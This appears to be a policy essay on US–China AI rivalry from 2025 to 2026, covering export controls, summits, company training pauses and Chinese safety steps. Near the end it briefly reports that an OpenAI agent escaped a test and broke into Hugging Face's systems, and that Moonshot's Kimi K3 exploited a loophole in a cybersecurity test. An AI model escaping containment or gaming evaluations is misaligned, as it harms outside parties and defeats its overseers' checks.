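On 20 January 2025, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a model that could rival those of leading American firms. The American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". Trump called it a "wakeup call", and a sell-off wiped more than a trillion dollars from the value of major AI companies, according to Defense One's *To China, DeepSeek is more than an app*.

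Andreessen's comparison with Sputnik is apt in a way he may not have intended, because outsiders could judge R1's performance much better than its production, as with the early Soviet missiles. Anyone could download R1 and test it, but few could tell how many chips DeepSeek had or how it had obtained them.

Several American measures that seem to be responses to R1 began before the model's release or before the sell-off that followed. The AI Diffusion Rule, published five days before R1, sorted countries into three groups and limited how much computing power most of them could buy, partly to stop China from using data centres in other countries. Trump ordered work on a national AI plan on 23 January, before the sell-off, although his officials wrote most of it afterwards. The plan, published in July, promoted exports of American chips and models to friendly countries.

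In March, the bureau added 42 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, and that spring it restricted the H20. Kot cites news reports that DeepSeek researchers' alleged ties to the Chinese armed forces may have motivated some of the new restrictions. But the list had grown by an average of about 150 Chinese names a year since 2019, usually in batches, so adding 42 was not unusual. The H20 restriction is more likely to have been a reaction to R1, since a Chinese company had just shown how much it could do with a weakened Nvidia chip. If so, the alarm did not last, because Washington approved H20 sales that August.

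Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the United States ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI in October 2026, and that China's commerce ministry protested. The order came 21 months after R1's release, and by then American officials had many newer Chinese models to worry about.

Chinese commentators were more interested in what R1 showed about their own country. Pan Helin, an expert with the industry ministry, presented it as proof that China could follow its own technological path without relying on American chips. Hu Xijin, a nationalist former newspaper editor, wrote that sanctions had "failed to block China's progress". For both, R1 meant that China was less vulnerable, which a security-seeking state would welcome. But Xu Bingjun, a researcher at a Beijing think tank, wrote that R1 could revolutionise battlefield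 intelligence, and an American official could reasonably find that worrying.

Pan's claim of independence was premature. According to Defense One, DeepSeek mainly used H800s, the chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules, and probably drew on a stockpile of tens of thousands of other Nvidia chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, acknowledged that limited access to advanced chips could hold the company back. Opponents could therefore say the controls had failed, while supporters could say the government had left a loophole open for a year. Nobody could tell from R1 alone which side was right, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with unrestricted chips or with none.

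### How far behind China seemed in 2026

By 2026, American judgments of China's position varied by part of the industry. The rule on H200 sales was based on the assumption of a comfortable American lead in chips, since its conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from overtaking America's. In April, however, the chairmen of two House committees asked for tighter limits on chipmaking equipment as China appeared to be making breakthroughs that Washington had long tried to prevent, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026). The November rule suggests that officials still thought Chinese companies wanted American chips badly enough to rent them overseas.

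The gap looked smaller in AI models. Jie Tang forecast that China would match Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which implied that China was less than nine months behind. As the head of a Chinese AI company, though, Tang had reason to be optimistic.

Lerner, Narain and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 14 million Chinese patents in *Chinese Sputnik Moments?*. Focusing on technologies that the Pentagon considers critical, they found that Chinese patents did not decline in quality relative to American ones as their number grew. Fewer than one in ten of these patents involved an inventor with American training or work experience. Patents do not measure the gap in AI directly, and a country can hold many patents without being able to make the best chips. But if Chinese research depends so little on people trained in the United States, much of its progress would probably have continued whatever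 Washington did.

### Fear, ambition and existing plans

Historians cannot yet read the internal papers behind either episode, and the public record shows both fear and a sense of opportunity. The October 2022 rule is full of fears about Chinese weapons. Sullivan also saw an opportunity. He said in his speech that, after the sanctions on Russia, export controls could be "a new strategic asset" for penalizing adversaries and wearing down their forces. The reaction to R1 was also mixed. The "wakeup call" suggested fear of losing the lead, while the AI plan presented the technology as something to sell.

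The 2022 controls also grew out of earlier ones. The first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and in 2020 it restricted chips that foreign factories made for the company with American technology. In the months before October 2022, the bureau told individual companies to stop supplying certain AI chips. Chinese progress therefore did not start the American programme in 2022, but the new controls extended it from named companies to a whole country, a large change that officials attributed to military-civil fusion.

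China showed no restraint in either episode, so neither is evidence of how the United States would respond if it did. There is more evidence about how China behaved when American restrictions were light.

### What China did when restrictions were light

Supporters of the deterrence model can point to the decades before 2018, when American companies sold China a wide range of chip technology. According to the Congressional Research Service, this trade helped China develop competitive capabilities, and Beijing limited foreign companies' access to its market as its own companies improved. When foreign companies met Beijing's demands for technology, it pressed for more. Between 2015 and 2021, the American company Cadence illegally sold chip-design tools to a Chinese military university that worked on supercomputers.

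Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a Washington think tank, made the deterrence case to a House panel in April 2026. He compared selling advanced AI chips to China with "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026).

This record is good evidence that China uses the technology it can get, including for its armed forces. It is weaker evidence that China is a greedy state, because a state seeking only security might well have done the same. American companies were also selling for profit, so Beijing had little reason to see the sales as a gesture of goodwill or a sign of weakness.

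The best evidence for the spiral model is China's response to the export controls. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the controls made limited progress towards constraining Chinese AI and advanced chips but "clearly accelerated" an existing drive for self-reliance. The controls did not start that drive, which began at least eight years earlier. But they gave Chinese companies a reason to buy worse chips from local suppliers, which the companies had little reason to do when they could buy Nvidia's best.

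Mistrust may also explain why Beijing did not welcome the return of the H20. After Washington approved sales in 2025, Chinese officials raised security concerns about the chip and effectively blacklisted another that Nvidia had designed for China. Having lost its supply once, Beijing might well prefer not to depend on the same supplier again. But the Congressional Research Service suggests that Beijing may have been using these concerns to press for more advanced chips and an end to the limits on high-bandwidth memory. That would fit the deterrence model, which predicts that a rival will respond to a concession by demanding more.

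Chinese purchases of the H200 could help separate these explanations. If Beijing was holding out for better chips, it would probably let its companies buy the H200 in large numbers. If it mainly wanted to escape dependence, it would probably discourage them from buying the H200 too, at least where a Chinese chip can do the job. Low sales alone would not confirm the second explanation, however, because the American conditions on quantity, testing and customers would also reduce sales.

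## How rivals have read offers and acts of AI restraint

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200 chips and was trying to build its own supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If he is right, Beijing did not rush to accept Washington's offer, although the conditions on the sales may also have discouraged buyers.

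The deterrence model claims that rivals exploit concessions. Restraint in AI itself would test this claim better than chip sales, which are a commercial concession. Since 2024, the American and Chinese governments have made several statements about limits on AI, and American companies have paused some of their own work. To judge whether anyone exploited these steps, we need to know what each side gave up.

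### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping stated that humans, not AI, must keep control over nuclear weapons. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing, describe this as a clear red line. But both sides probably gave up little by making this promise. Even a government planning a nuclear attack would want its own leaders to choose the moment, so a greedy state could make the same promise as a security seeker. Both countries also remained free to use AI elsewhere in their nuclear command systems, where the collection considers a complete ban unrealistic.

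After Donald Trump returned to office, he and Xi met in Busan in 2025, and both sides said they would continue to cooperate on AI. In May 2026, they agreed in Beijing to start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Before his talks with Xi, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed new limits. Xi said AI must stay "always under human control". Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that China's official account of the talks added that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

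Both governments put the results of the September summit in writing. The White House fact sheet promised a dialogue on risks and benefits, which would meet by November, and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement promised much the same (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). China's list of results begins with a general pledge to build a relationship of "strategic stability" (Xinhua, 2026, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*).

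The incident channel could reduce the risk that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. But Berkowitz points out that the White House did not explain which incidents would qualify or what each government would have to tell the other. A channel also works only if the other government answers, and Thorbecke (2026) recalls in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line in 2023, after a Chinese balloon flew over the United States.

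Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi repeated his call for human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). China's official account covered the AI talks in a single line about coordination, security risks and human control. Trump told reporters that the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

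Bessent went further the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that a human must be involved in launching any major operation. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Thorbecke calls it "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation".

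The Commerce Department had announced its November chip controls on the Monday before the meeting. Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese officials trying to judge American intentions therefore had good reason to give more weight to a detailed regulation that hurt Chinese companies than to a vague spoken promise about military AI.

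### American companies slow some of their work

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them had gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the stricter containment under which the company now trains these models. A foreign government could learn little from the September pause about whether the United States wanted to compete less, because a company racing as hard as it could might also have stopped to fix the same safety failure.

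Anthropic's delay is a better candidate for an act of restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). The company's smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

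In September, Amodei had already called for slower AI development, but only to the extent that democracies could slow down without losing their companies' lead over China. That limit makes a slowdown easier to defend in Washington but removes most of the slowdown's value as reassurance. A Chinese official who fears what the United States might do with a lead will not feel much safer because American companies promise to slow down while keeping it.

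Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, but Congress had not passed it by early December. As a signal to Beijing, the bill mainly showed that some American politicians wanted a halt.

### Losing a lead and inviting exploitation

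When reporters asked Trump in September whether the AI industry should slow down, he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. He added that whoever wins the AI race "wins". Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, relays these remarks from Reuters. Trump also said he would put guardrails in place, but dismissed people who warned about AI as "very negative forces". House Speaker Mike Johnson also accepted the need for some safety measures, but said Congress would not lead the way in regulating AI safety and that losing the American edge would be a "national security threat".

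Trump's argument does not require the deterrence model. If China is six months behind and both countries make a month's progress every month, a six-week halt by every American company would cut the gap to four and a half months even if nobody in Beijing noticed. Only a smaller gap would suggest that China had sped up, as the deterrence model predicts, and it might have done so for reasons unrelated to the pause.

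The gap might also shrink by less than this example suggests, because Chinese companies learn from American ones. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) say in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that DeepSeek almost certainly trained R1 on the output of Western models. If followers depend on the leader for some of their progress, a pause by the leader will slow them too. Trump could still be right that a pause would shrink the US lead, but no one has shown by how much.

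### How Beijing read the calls for a slowdown

China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September proposal two days after Reuters reported it, when its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, told the Global Times that Americans worried China would catch up faster if the United States slowed down. He warned against using AI governance to lock in an existing lead or hold back other countries. Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, said the United States would not be able to constrain China's progress.

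According to Thorbecke, Beijing saw the calls to slow AI development as an attempt to hold China back. Neither model's usual account of restraint fits this reaction. Chinese officials did not publicly treat the proposals as a sign of American weakness, which the deterrence model would predict, and they were not reassured, which the spiral model would predict. The Soviet scientists who refused to believe that Nixon had given up biological weapons were similarly suspicious. They were wrong about the American programme, but the Chinese reading of Amodei's proposal was largely accurate, since he had said openly that a slowdown should preserve the American lead.

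These comments are better evidence of China's public position than of its leaders' private beliefs. The foreign ministry was answering an American executive who had described Chinese success as a danger, so it was unlikely to respond warmly. The Global Times chooses which scholars to quote. A Chinese official might denounce the proposals in public while privately hoping that American companies would adopt them.

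Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, made the clearest Chinese suggestion of going faster. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the risks that American companies were debating, and said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too, though he also acknowledged the need for balance. He was not saying that American hesitation had created an opening. Huawei sells AI chips, so it would profit if Chinese developers took his advice.

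### Precautions by Chinese companies

Some Chinese companies became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. Developers had published a safety report with only 3.6 per cent of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to an analysis cited by Thorbecke. Tencent then published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests of the model's most serious risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek hired a third party to test whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 and released it in stages, and Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed.

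Safety reports and outside tests are useful, but they count as restraint only if they lead a company to give something up. Moonshot did so when it removed a capability its model could have had. Alibaba held back its strongest model from open release, though it may have done so to charge for access. Neither step shows that a Chinese company slowed its training.

It is also uncertain whether these companies were responding to American restraint. They had seen alarming incidents that gave them reason to worry about their own products, whatever Anthropic or OpenAI did. In July, one of OpenAI's agents, an AI system that acts on its own, escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a cybersecurity test, according to the American company Frontier Security. If Chinese and American companies both adopted safety measures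 because of such incidents, the measures could look like reciprocity.

Chinese officials were also moving towards tighter rules. In September, China published a new version of its AI safety framework that explicitly covered the risk of losing control and warned of a "self-accelerating trend" in the technology. Officials later announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use. Thorbecke thinks the Communist Party has little reason to tolerate autonomous systems that might weaken its grip on the country. If so, China could adopt strict controls even if it thought American proposals were a trick, so such controls would not show that American restraint had reassured it.

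### The American case against agreements

Dodge and Hochberg argue that any agreement to limit AI would put the United States at a disadvantage. Dodge, a co-author of the 2021 study that disputed the action–reaction account of the Cold War, works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They expect that American companies would obey an agreement because courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They also think China wants international limits because it is behind in advanced models and chips, and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up.

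They doubt that inspectors could catch a violation, because one AI model can write a legal document, plan an online fraud and help design a protein on the same day without any change that an inspector could count. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record of keeping arms control agreements as precedents. They would rather deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud services and expertise while American companies advance as quickly as possible. They cite estimates that America's control over these inputs will be half as strong in five to ten years.

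This argument is right about the difficulty of inspection, and the Biological Weapons Convention shows what a state can hide from a treaty that has no inspectors. But wanting to slow the leader is weak evidence that China is greedy, since a security seeker would want the same. Dodge and Hochberg also acknowledge that Chinese buyers evade export controls. They cite a Reuters review of more than fifty public tender documents, which found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking to use restricted American chips through cloud services. If the United States struggles to find out who is using its chips, a policy of denial has some of the same weaknesses as a treaty.

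Their objection also applies mainly to agreements that would cap what each country can build, and the United States and China have made no such agreement. China would gain little military advantage by breaking a promise to hold talks or report accidents.

Critics in the United States and China think the other country wants to use limits on AI to improve its position. Americans fear that agreements would help China catch up, while Chinese scholars fear that they would keep China behind. Both fears can be reasonable because they concern different proposals. A pause by American companies alone would narrow the gap, whereas a freeze on both countries would preserve it. Almost any proposal will therefore favour one side, and the other side can suspect a selfish motive even if the proposal's supporters sincerely care about safety.

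### The Chinese case that mistrust is the problem

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, offers an explanation closer to the spiral model. (She is not the Xiao who studied the AlphaGo match.) In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) argues that Chinese and American competition in AI has many features of Herz's security dilemma. In her account, China's industrial plans and growing investment in technology made Americans fear losing their lead. Washington responded with export controls and a plan to win the AI race, and China saw this response as an attempt to contain it.

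Xiao thinks the two countries can escape by rebuilding basic trust in small steps. Each should name the sensitive areas where it will not cooperate, stop expanding them, and work with the other on AI safety outside them. She treats the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as proof that rivals can still agree on matters of survival. In the June 2026 collection, she adds that governments may mistake technical failures for hostile acts more often as AI becomes more autonomous, which gives both sides a practical reason to keep talking.

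Her account explains how two states that want only security could have reached this point, but it does not establish that China is such a state. She presents the Chinese programmes that alarmed Washington as ordinary development and does not ask whether China might also want power for purposes other than security. As an official at a leading Chinese university, she would find it difficult to say in public that it does.

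In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), a Peking University essay that also appears in the Tsinghua collection, Qi comes closer to admitting such ambitions. He describes a spiral in which each country fears falling behind and answers the other's deployments with its own, so that both could "win the race but lose security". But he says this is more than a security dilemma, because each country also hopes new technology will change the status quo in its favour. In Glaser's terms, Qi is describing two insecure greedy states. It is striking that a Chinese scholar writes this about his own country, even though he says the same of the United States.

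Qi observes that American military leaders have tried to signal restraint and that China has repeatedly denied seeking an arms race, yet neither country is willing to look weak in military AI. He therefore proposes a modest role for a crisis channel. Officials would use it to establish whether an AI failure was real, whether someone had faked it and whether it was spreading, and leave blame for later. This could help even if both governments were right to suspect the worst of each other's aims.

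### Whether any step tested the models

The deterrence model can be tested fairly only when a state gives up something of value, its rival can see that it has, and the restraint lasts long enough for the rival to change its plans. The official agreements of 2024–2026 don't meet the first condition, since neither government gave up a weapon, a model or a chip. The two pauses at OpenAI were public but lasted about two weeks or less, so a Chinese company that wanted to exploit one would have struggled to obtain more chips or begin a major training run before the pause ended.

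Anthropic's delay is longer, and the company chose it without being forced to by an accident. But as of 5 December 2026, only five days had passed since the announcement, too few to judge how Chinese developers would respond. The delay also binds only Anthropic, so its American competitors can carry on. Because Anthropic can continue its smaller experiments, it may lose much less than six weeks of progress.

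Chinese officials would also have trouble confirming that Anthropic had waited. The superpowers could detect each other's large nuclear tests from abroad, but Beijing has no comparable instrument for checking whether the computers in an American data centre are training a new model or serving customers with an old one.
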